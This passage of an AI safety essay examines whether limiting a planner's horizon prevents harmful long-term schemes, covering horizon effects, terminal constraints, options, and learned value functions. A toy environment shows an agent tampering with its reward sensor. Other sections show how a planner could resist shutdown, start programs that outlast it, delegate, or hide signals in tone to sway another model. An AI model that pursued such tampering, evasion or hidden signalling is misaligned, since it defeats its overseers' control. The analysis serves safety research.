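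When the planner used the benchmark's own reward, it got the box to the target as fast as it could but left the robot in "unrecoverable postures". The simulation stopped as soon as the box arrived, so falling over did not lower the score. The walking task normally stops after 2 seconds, and the planner scored fairly well up to that point. When the researchers let the simulation continue, the median reward dropped almost to zero.

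Meser and colleagues blame the reward and the short runs. The 0.35-second planning horizon probably contributed too, because a person-sized body takes longer than that to fall, but they did not report a test with longer horizons. They fixed the problem by adding terms to the reward for the height of the head, the height of the pelvis above the feet, and whether the centre of mass lies between the feet. With these terms, the walking robot kept the maximum reward of 1 after the 2-second mark. Each term scores the robot's current posture, so a planner whose horizon is too short to include a fall still loses reward when one is becoming likely.

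*Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022) reports exploits by agents controlling a simulated robot arm. One agent used a single cube to collect three bonuses meant to be given once each. Another pushed aside a correctly placed box so that the episode would not end. The paper links these exploits to the "horizon length", but it uses the term for the number of steps collected before each round of training, so they are not evidence about how far a planner should look ahead.

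### Late damage and the horizon effect

The falling robot also illustrates the opposite problem, in which a planner causes harm because it does not look far enough ahead. Suppose an action earns b within N steps and causes damage H afterwards. A planner with a cutoff of N steps scores the action b, however large H is. The same cutoff that makes the planner turn down a profitable long-term scheme also makes it accept any amount of later damage in return for a small immediate gain.

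Discounting causes a milder version of the problem. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, damage 500 steps later has a weight of about 0.0066. A loss of 100 then counts as about 0.66, so the agent will accept it for an immediate reward of 1.

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this problem in chess programs the horizon effect in 1973. A program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead cannot distinguish a loss it has avoided from one it has delayed beyond the end of its search.

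Suppose a chess program searches two half-moves deep, its own move and the opponent's reply. The opponent is about to capture its trapped bishop, which is worth three pawns. The program can offer a pawn that the opponent has to take first. Within two half-moves it then loses a pawn instead of the bishop, so it makes the offer. On the next move the bishop is still trapped, and the program offers another pawn. After losing three pawns this way, it loses the bishop as well, for a total loss worth six pawns. It would have lost only three pawns' worth by giving up the bishop at once.

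Chess programs score the last position they search, usually by counting pieces and judging their placement. The score is misleading if something important is about to happen. The usual remedy, quiescence search, extends the search in unstable positions, such as those with captures pending, until the position is quiet enough to score. This only works if a simple rule can recognise an unstable position. It helps little against slow threats, and human players used to beat strong programs by building up small advantages that took effect beyond the program's search depth.

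Holtman counts this kind of weakness as a safety benefit, since people fighting a short-sighted agent could exploit it. But in ordinary use, the same weakness leads the agent to overlook slow damage that its operators would want it to prevent.

### A car that cannot see far enough to stop

Braking shows how long a horizon has to be to prevent a particular kind of harm. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a) and a time of v/a. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres and 4 seconds.

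Suppose the car's planner simulates 1.5 seconds and gives no weight to anything later. At a constant 20 m/s, the car covers 30 metres in that time, so an obstacle in the road first affects the plan when it is 30 metres away. If the car brakes as hard as it can from then on, its speed v at the obstacle satisfies

v² = 20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100

and it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. A reaction time of half a second would use up 10 of the 30 metres and raise the speed of the collision to about 14 m/s.

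A planner that tries to maintain speed may hit the obstacle at more than 10 m/s, because it can avoid a collision within its 1.5-second window without braking hard. If it brakes at only 1 m/s², the car travels 28.9 metres in that time and is still short of the obstacle. By the time every plan in the window requires hard braking, the car has used up some of the distance it needed for braking.

With a 2-second horizon, the planner would detect the obstacle 40 metres away but might still start braking too late, because very light braking from that distance is enough to avoid a collision for the next 2 seconds. A horizon of at least 4 seconds covers the whole stop, so any plan that avoids a collision for that long leaves the car able to stop.

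*Interaction-aware Traffic Prediction and Scenario-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) defines a "minimal stopping horizon" for a motorway driving system, based on the car's initial speed and its strongest braking. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the traffic, a planner that looks at least that far ahead and starts with a safe plan will keep finding safe plans. The car in the paper's example would need to look at least four seconds ahead, or 40 steps of a tenth of a second.

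### Terminal constraints

Such proofs establish recursive feasibility, which means that if the planner finds an acceptable plan at the first decision, an acceptable plan will exist at every later one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that replanning at each step does not automatically guarantee this. The car with a 1.5-second horizon, for example, replans constantly and still reaches a point where every plan ends in a collision.

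*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) describes two ways to guarantee that the controller can always find another safe plan. One is to make the horizon long enough, but for most systems the required length is unknown and may be more than the computer can handle in the time available. The more common method is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a chosen set of safe states. The set must be control-invariant, meaning that from any state in the set, some allowed action keeps the system inside it.

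The argument that this works is short:

1. At the first decision, the planner finds an acceptable plan of N steps that ends in the safe set.
2. It carries out the first action. If the world model is correct, the system reaches the state the planner predicted.
3. The other N−1 actions are still acceptable, and they still lead to the safe set.
4. Because the set is control-invariant, the planner can add one more action at the end that keeps the system inside it.
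5. The result is an acceptable plan of N steps for the new state. The planner may find a better one, but it always has this one to fall back on.

The guarantee no longer depends on N being large. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the terminal set as the only constraint in such a planner that can control what happens after the prediction ends.

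The simplest safe state for a car is standing still. If every 1.5-second plan had to end with the car at rest, it could never travel faster than 7.5 m/s, the most speed it can lose in that time. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) explains that, in general, a smaller terminal set (the states in which a plan may end) leaves fewer starting states from which any acceptable plan exists.

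A motorway planner therefore needs a larger set of permitted end states. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) lets the car be moving at the end of a plan, provided it could then brake to a stop without hitting anything. The stopping distance allows for the system's reaction time and the time the brakes take to reach full force. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses a similar constraint based on braking distance. If someone commands the vehicle to drive into a wall, the constraint brings it to a stop.

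In the worked example, a plan that holds 20 m/s for 1.5 seconds is now acceptable only if there are 70 metres of clear road, 30 for the plan and 40 for the stop after it. Once the obstacle is closer than that, the plan must include some braking, and the car stops in time. The simulation still lasts 1.5 seconds, but the planner now needs information about the road beyond the simulated part. If its sensors reached only 30 metres, it would have to treat everything further away as blocked and drive no faster than about 17 m/s.

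The guarantee also depends on an accurate world model. The dissertation on robot navigation says that recursive feasibility assumes a prediction model that matches the real system and its sensors, and that the terminal sets used at successive decisions must be compatible. Two of its chapters address the remaining challenge of building a suitable set from obstacles the robot observes only while it is running. The paper on signed distance fields likewise says that its approach does not directly prove feasibility when observations are noisy.

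Designers can also apply a terminal constraint to the tampering environment by requiring every plan to end in state 0. No action leads back to a lower state, so an agent in state 0 can only work, whatever its cutoff or discount factor and however large the reading after a takeover. This is a stronger guarantee than a short horizon gives. But if an accident puts the agent in state 1, no plan can meet the constraint. The designers need to decide in advance what the agent should do then, such as switch itself off.

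The safe set is hard to choose. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance from its speed and brakes, but to define a safe set for reward tampering, designers would have to recognise every state in which tampering has begun, including those that look like ordinary progress on the task. If they could do that reliably, they could forbid those states directly and would have less need of a short horizon.

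Adding a terminal constraint to a short-sighted planner rules out some plans without raising the scores of the rest, so it doesn't give the planner a reason to invest in distant rewards. It could still motivate the planner to resist shutdown. If the designers leave "switched off" out of the safe set, a plan that ends with the agent switched off is not acceptable, so the planner has to look for a way to prevent any shutdown due within its window.

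## Why a limit on steps is not a limit on time

A driving planner's horizon converts easily into seconds because every step lasts a tenth of a second. Many other planners have no fixed step length. Each step is a decision, which might move a motor for a millisecond or commit the agent to a month of work. Setting the search depth to three limits a plan to three decisions but doesn't limit how long they take.

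### Actions that last longer than one step

Planning with actions of different lengths is known as temporal abstraction. In reinforcement learning, the usual form of a long action is the option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define it as a closed-loop policy for acting over a period of time, which means a rule that keeps responding to events while it runs. Their examples range from muscle twitches to going to lunch and travelling to a distant city. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an option has three parts:

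- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option can start
- a policy that picks the low-level actions while the option runs
- a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option stops in a given state.

An ordinary action is an option that lasts exactly one step, so a planner can mix actions and options freely. If β is the same in every state, an option lasts 1/β steps on average, but individual runs vary widely. With β at 0.01, the average is 100 steps, and about one run in twenty lasts more than 300. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes, the agent may then make its high-level decisions at irregular intervals. Such a problem is called a semi-Markov decision process, which *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes as one in which the agent picks a high-level action, the environment runs for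 a random length of time, and the agent collects the reward from that whole period before it decides again.

A planner can also build long actions out of shorter ones. Suppose its lowest level chooses an action every tenth of a second, and each step at a higher level lasts as long as ten steps at the level below.

| Level | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
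| 5 | 17 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 7 | 28 hours | 3.5 days |
| 9 | 116 days | 347 days |

The search depth is three in every row.

Options can also make a short cutoff ineffective. In the six-state tampering environment, an agent in state 0 keeps working under a cutoff of five steps, because the first large sensor reading arrives on the sixth step. But if the planner has an option that tampers five times in a row, and the cutoff counts decisions, a cutoff of two decisions no longer prevents tampering. The agent can choose this option and then take one reading of 10, which is more than the 2 it would get from two "work" actions. If the option also includes the first reading, the agent will tamper even with a cutoff of one decision.

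Limiting the number of decisions favours long options even when the agent isn't trying to evade the limit. "Work for an hour" earns more reward than "work for a second", so a planner that adds up the reward from three decisions will tend to choose the longest options available.

The discount factor γ has a similar ambiguity. In the textbook, the planner discounts every low-level step inside an option, so a reward that follows a k-step option has a weight of γᵏ. If the programmers instead apply γ once per decision, the discount doesn't depend on how long the option takes. At ten steps a second and a γ of 0.99, a reward that follows a one-hour option has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ under the first rule and 0.99 under the second.

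### Planners with several time scales

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with up to four levels, each with its own learned world model. One step at the lowest level covers five steps of the environment, and a step at each higher level covers twice as many as one at the level below. The top level searches for a sequence of long actions whose last predicted state is close to the goal. The first state in that plan becomes a subgoal for the level below, which makes a finer plan to reach it, and so on down to the motor commands. The agent carries out ten environment steps and then plans again from scratch.

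One test was to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze to a place about 82 environment steps away. The researchers compared the hierarchies with a flat planner, which has only the lowest level.

| Planner | Steps simulated at the top level | Environment steps covered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 23 | 115 | 18% |
| Two levels | 9 | 90 | 39% |
| Three levels | 5 | 100 | 73% |
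| Four levels | 3 | 120 | 63% |

The four-level planner simulates the fewest steps at its top level but looks furthest ahead. A rule limiting each level to five steps would mostly restrict the flat planner, which was already the worst at the task, by shortening its horizon to 25 environment steps. The three- and four-level planners would be unaffected.

Adding levels did not always help. In a block-pushing task, success fell from 45 per cent with two levels to under 1 per cent with four, probably because the recorded runs were too short to give the upper levels enough training examples.

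In the maze, the higher levels represented the robot's position but not the details of how its legs were placed. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped with planning, but it could be a drawback for safety because a check on the top-level plan might miss harm that begins and ends within a single long step.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else, given only a picture of the finished scene. This required it to move away from its final position first. A flat planner that looked six steps ahead never succeeded. A planner with two high-level steps and two low-level steps succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with a cup and 60 per cent with a box.

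The arm's detour has the same structure as a harmful scheme that sets an agent back at first and benefits it later. A flat planner with a short horizon evaluates mainly the setback, while a planner with long steps can skip past it and evaluate the result. The experiment involved no harmful behaviour, but it shows that a planner taking a few long steps can find a plan that one taking more short steps misses.

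### The exchange between Byrnes and Holtman

When Holtman summarised his short-horizon agent online, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that human planning has no privileged "one timestep". He expected the same of future AI systems with human-level general ability. People think in flexible and somewhat illegible chunks that cover different lengths of time. "I will go to the store" is a single thought that stands for a large and unpredictable number of elementary actions. Byrnes asked how a short horizon could work in a system that plans like this.

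Holtman replied that one can treat planning in chunks as an approximation to planning in very small steps. The designers set the time step to something shorter than the interval between readings of the agent's fastest sensor, such as a millisecond. A one-hour horizon is then 3.6 million steps. Nobody has to simulate them all, because the agent learns three functions for each chunk C:

- X, the probability of each state the agent might be in when the chunk ends
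- T, the probability of each length of time the chunk might take
- U, the reward the agent can expect to collect during the chunk.

The planner strings chunks together and ends each simulated future when its estimated time is up. Holtman described the calculation in words. In a simple version, V(s, b) is the best expected reward from state s with b milliseconds left:

V(s, b) = max over chunks C of E[U + V(s′, b − t)]

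Here t is the time the chunk takes, s′ is the state it leads to, and V is zero once no time is left. Some simulated futures will run slightly over or under the limit, so the cutoff is approximate.

In the tampering environment, this method restores the cutoff's protection. The option that tampers five times uses up all of a five-step limit, so it scores 0, compared with 5 for working. But the planner has to correctly handle chunks that overrun the limit. Suppose one chunk tampers five times and then collects ten readings, for a total reward of 100, all of it after the fifth step. A planner that counts all of U for any chunk that starts in time will choose it. The designers have to exclude reward that arrives after the limit, or forbid chunks that could overrun it.

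### When a clock-based cutoff fails

Holtman acknowledged that his method fails if a system can learn X and U but not T. He thought this unlikely to be a problem, because the agent can store a time stamp with each observation and use these records to learn how long its chunks take. People are also fairly good at estimating how long their own activities last.

The two robot planners mostly support him. In H-JEPA every step has the same fixed length, so multiplying the number of steps by that length gives the time. The arm planner learned from segments of different lengths, from clips lasting up to four seconds. Its high-level model predicts the state at the end of a segment but not how long the segment will take, so it has a version of X without T. The recordings contain the times, so its designers could probably train it to predict durations as well.

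The method is less reliable for activities the agent has never tried. An agent that has only run errands has no record of how long it takes to found a company. Some durations are also hard to predict because they depend on when another person replies. The method may be impossible to apply if the chunks exist only as patterns inside a neural network, without a clear beginning and end between which to measure the time.

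Small errors in estimating duration can matter. If the agent estimates that five "tamper" actions will take four steps, a five-step limit appears to leave time for one reading of 10, so the agent tampers. Chunks whose durations the planner has underestimated also seem to fit more reward into the time available, so a planner looking for the highest score will tend to pick them.

Uncertain durations also cause a problem, even when the estimates are correct. Suppose the takeover has a one in 100,000 chance of finishing a step early, and the sensor would then read a million. Tampering then has an expected score of 10 within five steps, compared with 5 for working, so the agent tampers. The cutoff now has the same weakness as a discount factor, because a large enough score can outweigh a tiny probability.

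A time limit on execution would reduce some of these risks. An option normally keeps control until its stopping rule applies, however long that takes. If the designers interrupt any option that exceeds its estimated time, it cannot run indefinitely, even if the estimate is wrong.

### Choosing the size of a step

Farquhar and colleagues face the same question when training short-sighted agents. They define a step as ending when the agent gets a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to. Most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a web server. Their method does not prevent reward hacking within a step, so they advise making steps "safely smaller" than any in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They also recommend that steps be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

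If the number of steps is fixed, making each step smaller also shortens the horizon, so designers have to choose step size and the number of steps together. Dividing a task into smaller steps does not always make it easier to check. The DeepMind researchers suspect that a series of steps is harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because the agent can react differently to each response.

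In the tampering environment, the advice rules out any option that includes the whole takeover, since that would turn a multi-step exploit into a single-step one. The advice is harder to apply outside a toy example, because the harm an action can do depends little on how long it takes. A request to a server can delete a database in milliseconds, while an hour of sorting files might be harmless. A designer who follows the advice has to know the smallest action that could cause serious damage, which depends on the agent's abilities and permissions. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a weak agent could use long steps but that strongly superhuman agents might need very short ones, and they do not know how short.

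### Effects that outlast the planning window

Even a cutoff measured accurately in seconds limits only what the planner considers at one decision. Holtman's agent keeps replanning for as long as it runs, and a series of short plans can add up to a large change. Suppose an agent has a one-day horizon and its reward is the amount of money in an account at the end of the day. If it finds a way to increase the balance by 10 per cent each day, after 100 days it will have nearly 14,000 times as much without ever having planned more than a day ahead.

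Notes and other stored memory can carry a longer plan from one decision to the next. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon might get a reward for completing the next item in a file. If the file lists 30 one-hour stages of a project, the agent can complete all of them without planning beyond the current one. The long-term plan is in the file, which a person, another program or the agent itself might have written.

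In an experiment with the robot arm, such outside help raised the flat planner's success rate from 0 to 80 per cent without changing its search depth or world model. People gave the planner a picture of the moment when the gripper reaches the object, followed by the picture of the finished scene.

Programs that the agent starts can also keep running after the planning window ends. An agent with a one-minute horizon might start a program because it earns reward within that minute. The planner gives no weight to what the program does later, so if stopping it would take time from rewarded work, the agent will leave it running. Switching off the agent may not stop the program either. In Holtman's basic design for a safety interlock, a stopped agent performs a "null" action at every later step, which leaves its programs running. He mentions that a more advanced design could follow a prepared shutdown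 policy instead. Such a policy could end the programs if it had a complete record of them.

If an agent hands a task to another agent, the second agent may have a much longer planning horizon. A short-sighted agent has a reason to delegate a six-month project if it gets a reward as soon as it assigns the task.

A short-sighted agent's reward can also reflect later results if it depends on what another agent does next. In one of the DeepMind experiments, a language model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a second step used the rewritten text to accept or reject them. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. They trained the first step short-sightedly, but based its reward on how well a separate, frozen model then made the decision. The first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its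 text, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on those hints. The first model still had an incentive to influence the other model, even though it had none to cooperate with its own future self.

Designers could extend the time limit to whatever the agent sets in motion, for example by making its programs and permissions expire and giving any agent it employs the same cutoff. They would have to enforce this from outside, because the planner counts only what happens within its time limit and so gains nothing from cleaning up afterwards.

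## How learned value functions bring distant goals back

The guarantees of a short cutoff hold when the terminal value is zero. Many planners, including TD-MPC2 and MuZero, instead set it to a learned estimate of the later rewards, a technique that *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) calls bootstrapping. With a good enough estimate, a planner that simulates one step can choose the same actions as one that simulates thousands.

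### Why one simulated step can be enough

Let V*(s) be the total discounted reward an agent would collect from state s if it always acted optimally. The best it can do is take the best first action and continue optimally from there, so

V*(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γV*(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the action and s′ is the state that follows. The same equation holds for V*(s′), so one can substitute it into the right-hand side, and then do the same again for the state after that. After D−1 substitutions, the result is

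V*(s) = max over plans of D actions of [discounted reward during the plan + γᴰV*(z)]

where z is the state at the end of the plan. The part in brackets is exactly the score that a planner of depth D gives a plan if its terminal value is V*. The equation holds for every D, so the best plan starts with an action that is optimal for the endless task, whether D is 1 or 100. If chance plays a part, the rewards become averages and the planner has to let later actions depend on earlier events.

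*Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) states formally that every policy that looks one step ahead using the optimal value function, V*, is optimal, and that every optimal policy with a fixed rule for each state is of this kind. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018) explains that the value function makes no difference to a robot arm that plans all the way to the goal, but entirely determines the arm's behaviour if it doesn't plan at all.

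In the tampering environment with γ at 0.99, state 5 is worth 10/(1−0.99), or 1,000. Each step further away multiplies this by 0.99, so V* is 990 in state 4, 980 in state 3, 970 in state 2, 961 in state 1 and 951 in state 0. A planner in state 0 that simulates a single step scores the two actions as follows:

- tamper: 0 + 0.99 × 961 = 951
- work: 1 + 0.99 × 951 = 942

The planner tampers, although the first large sensor reading is six steps away. With a terminal value of zero, the same planner would score tampering at 0 and working at 1. Working forever is worth only 100, but working now scores 942 because V* includes the value of starting to tamper one step later.

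The two scores differ by less than 1 per cent, so a learned value function must be fairly accurate for the planner to find the scheme from this distance. If its estimate is 5 too low for state 1 and 5 too high for state 0, the planner works. A planner with poor value estimates may therefore be as harmless as one with none, but more training could change that.

### What the terminal value does for a truck

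In *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) built a motorway controller on this result. They note that it holds exactly only if the planner and the value function use the same discount factor and no constraints apply after the planner's last step. They also cite work by Bertsekas showing that a few steps of planning correct much of the error in a rough value function.

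Their simulated truck drives on a three-lane road among vehicles that react to it. They ran each version of the controller 100 times. These are the results for planners that simulate only one step:

| What the planner adds after its one simulated step | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| The cost of following a simple driving rule for 10 more steps | 39% |
| The cost of following the same rule for 20 more steps | 43% |
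| Learned values | 0% |

The planner with no terminal value kept its speed behind slow vehicles until it was too late to brake. With learned values, being close to a slow vehicle carried a high cost, so the truck kept its distance. Simulating a second step, 0.4 seconds further ahead, also prevented collisions without a terminal value. The best controller overall combined three steps with learned values. Its average cost per step was 329, compared with 754 for a five-step planner without them.

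The terminal value helped here because the designers wanted the truck to avoid the distant outcome. A learned value function makes late damage count as well as late rewards. In tests with a simulated hopping robot in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019), a planner ranked its plans almost correctly when it looked 80 steps ahead but misjudged them at short horizons. According to the paper, a short-horizon planner with weak or missing value estimates can make catastrophic mistakes.

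### How training lengthens the horizon

An agent usually learns an approximation of V* by repeating two stages. The planner chooses actions using the current value estimates, and the learning algorithm then refits the estimates to the rewards that this behaviour earns. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021), for example, fits a terminal value to data gathered while the planner runs. Each refit lets the next round of planning take account of outcomes further away.

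Suppose training in the tampering environment starts with the values of an agent that always works, which are 100 in states 0 to 4 and 1,000 in state 5. The planner simulates one step, and γ is 0.99. The table lists the values at the start of each round and the states in which the planner then tampers.

| Round | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Tampers in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
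| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 990 | 1,000 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 980 | 990 | 1,000 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 970 | 980 | 990 | 1,000 | 1 to 4 |
| 5 | 100 | 961 | 970 | 980 | 990 | 1,000 | 0 to 4 |

In the first round, a planner in state 3 scores tampering at 0.99 × 100 = 99 and working at 1 + 99 = 100, so it chooses to work. After the refit raises the value of state 4 to 990, tampering from state 3 scores 980. The value of the takeover moves back one state per round, and by the fifth round the agent tampers from the start.

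A planner that simulates D steps learns to tamper in D more states each round. With a depth of 3, it tampers in states 2, 3 and 4 in the first round and in every state in the second. At that depth, it would need 334 complete rounds to learn a scheme 1,000 steps long. Search depth therefore affects how quickly the agent learns to value a distant outcome, but doesn't determine how distant the outcome can be.

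Efroni and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches an optimal policy at any search depth of one or more. At depth h, each round multiplies the largest shortfall from the optimal value by γʰ or less. With a γ of 0.99, the shortfall therefore halves within 69 rounds at depth 1, or 23 at depth 3. The tampering example improves much faster than this bound requires. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) adds that deeper search reduces the number of rounds needed, but the computing time per round can grow exponentially with depth.

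This makes safety testing harder. A tester who starts the agent in state 0 after the first round will see it work rather than tamper. After the fifth round, the agent tampers, even though its search depth, world model and reward function are the same. To find out what a shallow planner is aiming for, a tester needs to know the state of its value function as well as its search depth.

### Which states the agent has to visit

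The table assumes that the learning algorithm refits the value of every state in each round. An agent that learns only from its own experience, starts in state 0 and always works will never see state 5. Its data will contain no large readings, so the refits will have no large values to spread to other states.

Accidental tampering can supply the missing visits to state 5. If an agent tampers by accident once every 200 steps on average and each run lasts 500 steps, about one run in nine will reach state 5. Once the agent has learned to tamper on purpose in state 4, four accidents are enough, and about one run in four will include that many. A world model can also supply these visits. Dreamer learns its values from imagined sequences of 16 steps, which are long enough to contain the whole takeover. If the world model correctly predicts the sensor reading in state 5, the agent can learn to value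 the takeover without ever carrying it out.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, used a similar process deliberately. Their planner had to steer a ball through a doorway to a goal shown in a picture. It originally scored each plan by how closely the predicted final image resembled the picture, which works near the goal but not from the other side of a wall. They collected runs that started near the goals, trained a new score to rate later images in a successful run as closer to the goal than earlier ones, and used it to plan from further away. They repeated this over eight successively wider regions, with three rounds in each.

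The success rate rose from 54 to 98 per cent with the same world model and planner settings. When the wall blocked the direct path, the number of successful runs rose from 4 to 22 out of 23. In a second maze, the success rate rose from 82 to 96 per cent. The method needs someone to choose starting positions near the goal. Nobody would deliberately start an agent next to a harmful outcome, so success would rise more slowly for a harmful scheme, unless useful work or accidents often took the agent close to that outcome.

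### Experiments with distant goals

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), an August preprint, isolated the effect of the final score. A simulated agent had to move between two rooms joined by a door. Its world model was latent, meaning it predicted a compressed description of the next camera image. The planner simulated 25 steps and scored each plan by how closely the last predicted description matched the description of a picture of the goal. The agent reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away.

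Singh then replaced the score without retraining the world model or the image encoder. The new score came from a small network that had learned from recorded runs to predict how many steps separate two images. This network acts as a value function, because if an agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the goal, the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. With the new score, the agent reached 98 per cent of the goals at both distances, while still simulating only 25 steps.

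The original score failed because it stopped rising with distance after about 80 units and fell after about 120, so the agent could improve it by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failed runs, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started. The learned score was also 24 per cent higher for two positions with the wall between them than for two positions the same distance apart without it. The agent reached 88 per cent of the distant goals when it used a score based on straight-line distance, which did not account for the wall.

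This is clear evidence that a learned score can extend a planner's reach, but it comes from one simple environment and a single training run of each world model. The result also depended on the model. With the weights released by the developers of the original system, the planner reached 34 per cent of distant goals using the learned score and 70 per cent using the straight-line score. Those weights predicted less accurately, and the learned score was unreliable with them.

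*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, September 2026) shows how little a planner can do when it looks only a few steps ahead and has a poor way of scoring plans. The study tested planners on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks that took an expert between 16 and 53 steps. Most of the planners simulated five steps and chose the plan whose simulated result was closest to a picture of the finished task.

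| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five steps, with no new observations after the first | 23% |
| Five steps, replanning after each observation | 30% |
| Thirty steps, replanning, with the same computation | 47% |
| Five steps, replanning, with expert subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

The problem persisted when the researchers replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92 to 41 per cent when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. They conclude that a planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs either nearby targets or a score that measures progress towards the goal. A learned value function is one way to provide such a score, but they did not test one.

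*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) describes a planner that predicts exactly and always finds the best short plan, yet never moves, because the route to the goal begins by leading away from it. The same planner reaches the goal when it is given a series of nearby waypoints. The paper also mentions terminal values as a known way to extend a short search.

These results suggest that search depth does limit a planner whose final score reflects only how close it is to the goal. They also show that such a planner fails at many useful tasks, so its developers have good reason to add learned values or waypoints, and the limit may not last.

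Learned values can eventually replace much of the search. In *Reducing the Planning Horizon Through Reinforcement Learning*, Dunbar, Rosman and colleagues (2022) gave an agent the same task repeatedly from different starting points. The agent learned a value function from the planner's choices and gradually passed control to a policy based on it. This considerably reduced how deeply the agent needed to search in symbolic planning problems and a gridworld with random events. The agent needed less search because of what it had learned, so the shallower search did not mean it had given up its distant goals.

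When the learned values are imperfect, some depth still helps. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a learned long-term value to each plan to stop a short planner from being myopic. In one test, a planner that simulated five steps did much better than one that simulated a single step. Simulating nine steps sped up learning but gave the same final performance as five.

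Accurate predictions of value can also make up for poor predictions of everything else. *VPFlow* (2026) trained a world model to predict the value of future states without requiring it to predict the states themselves. The model's imagined states drifted far from the real ones, but the agent still reached its goal. An overseer judging by the accuracy of those imagined states would have underestimated how far ahead the agent could plan.

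These experiments show that learned values can guide a short planner to a distant outcome, but they don't test the kind of safety at issue here. The researchers chose every distant goal, and no environment contained an overseer, an off-switch or a reward that the agent could tamper with. The truck study counted collisions, but its reward already penalised them. So the experiments don't show how likely ordinary training is to produce accurate values for a harmful scheme that the designers never meant to reward.

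### Values that count a fixed number of steps

A designer who wants a short horizon can keep the terminal value but restrict what it counts. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a value function that covers only the next h steps. In a form that assumes the best choice at each step, it is

Vʰ(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γVʰ⁻¹(s′)], with V⁰(s) = 0 in every state.

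An ordinary value function learns partly from its own estimates, so with enough refits it can come to reflect rewards at any distance. Here, V³ learns from V², V² from V¹, and V¹ from the immediate reward alone, so Vʰ cannot include rewards from beyond step h, however long training lasts.

A planner that simulates D steps and then applies Vʰ has a hard cutoff of D + h steps, with the same strengths and weaknesses as any other hard cutoff of that length. In the tampering environment, a planner with D = 3 that starts in state 0 works if h = 2 but tampers if h = 3.

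De Asis and colleagues also provide the more complicated kind of Q-learning that Holtman said a short cutoff would need. It uses a separate set of values for each horizon, so an agent that looks h steps ahead has to store and update h sets. If the agent is only predicting the results of a fixed policy, it can skip most of them by adding up several rewards at a time. For a horizon of 100, this reduces the work from 100 operations per step to 19. The shortcut is hard to use when the agent is also improving its choices, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next.

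De Asis and colleagues wanted to make learning more stable, not to make agents safer. Their argument for stability assumes that values for different horizons don't share network weights. A designer who relies on the cutoff for safety has another reason to keep the weights separate, because training on distant rewards could otherwise alter the short-horizon estimates.

Even an exact cutoff fails if the reward is a forecast. A company's share price today depends on what investors expect it to earn over the coming years. An agent whose reward is the share price one hour from now has a reason to start a ten-year project if the announcement will raise the price within the hour. Investors' expectations then serve as the terminal value, and no restriction on the agent's own value function will remove them.

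### Values of a trusted policy

Another option is to use the value function of a policy that people trust and never refit it to the planner's own behaviour. Hamze and colleagues avoided a method that estimates the value of one particular policy because it would bias the planner towards that policy, but a safety designer would want a bias towards a trusted policy.

In the tampering environment, using the values of an agent that always works is the same as stopping training in the first round of the table. States 0 to 4 are all worth 100, so a planner in state 0 gains nothing by moving closer to the sensor unless it can simulate the whole takeover, and it keeps working at any depth up to 4. At a depth of 5, a plan of five "tamper" actions ends in state 5 and scores 951, so the planner tampers. The longest safe depth is one step shorter than with a terminal value of zero, because the planner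 now counts the readings that follow state 5 even when its plan ends there.

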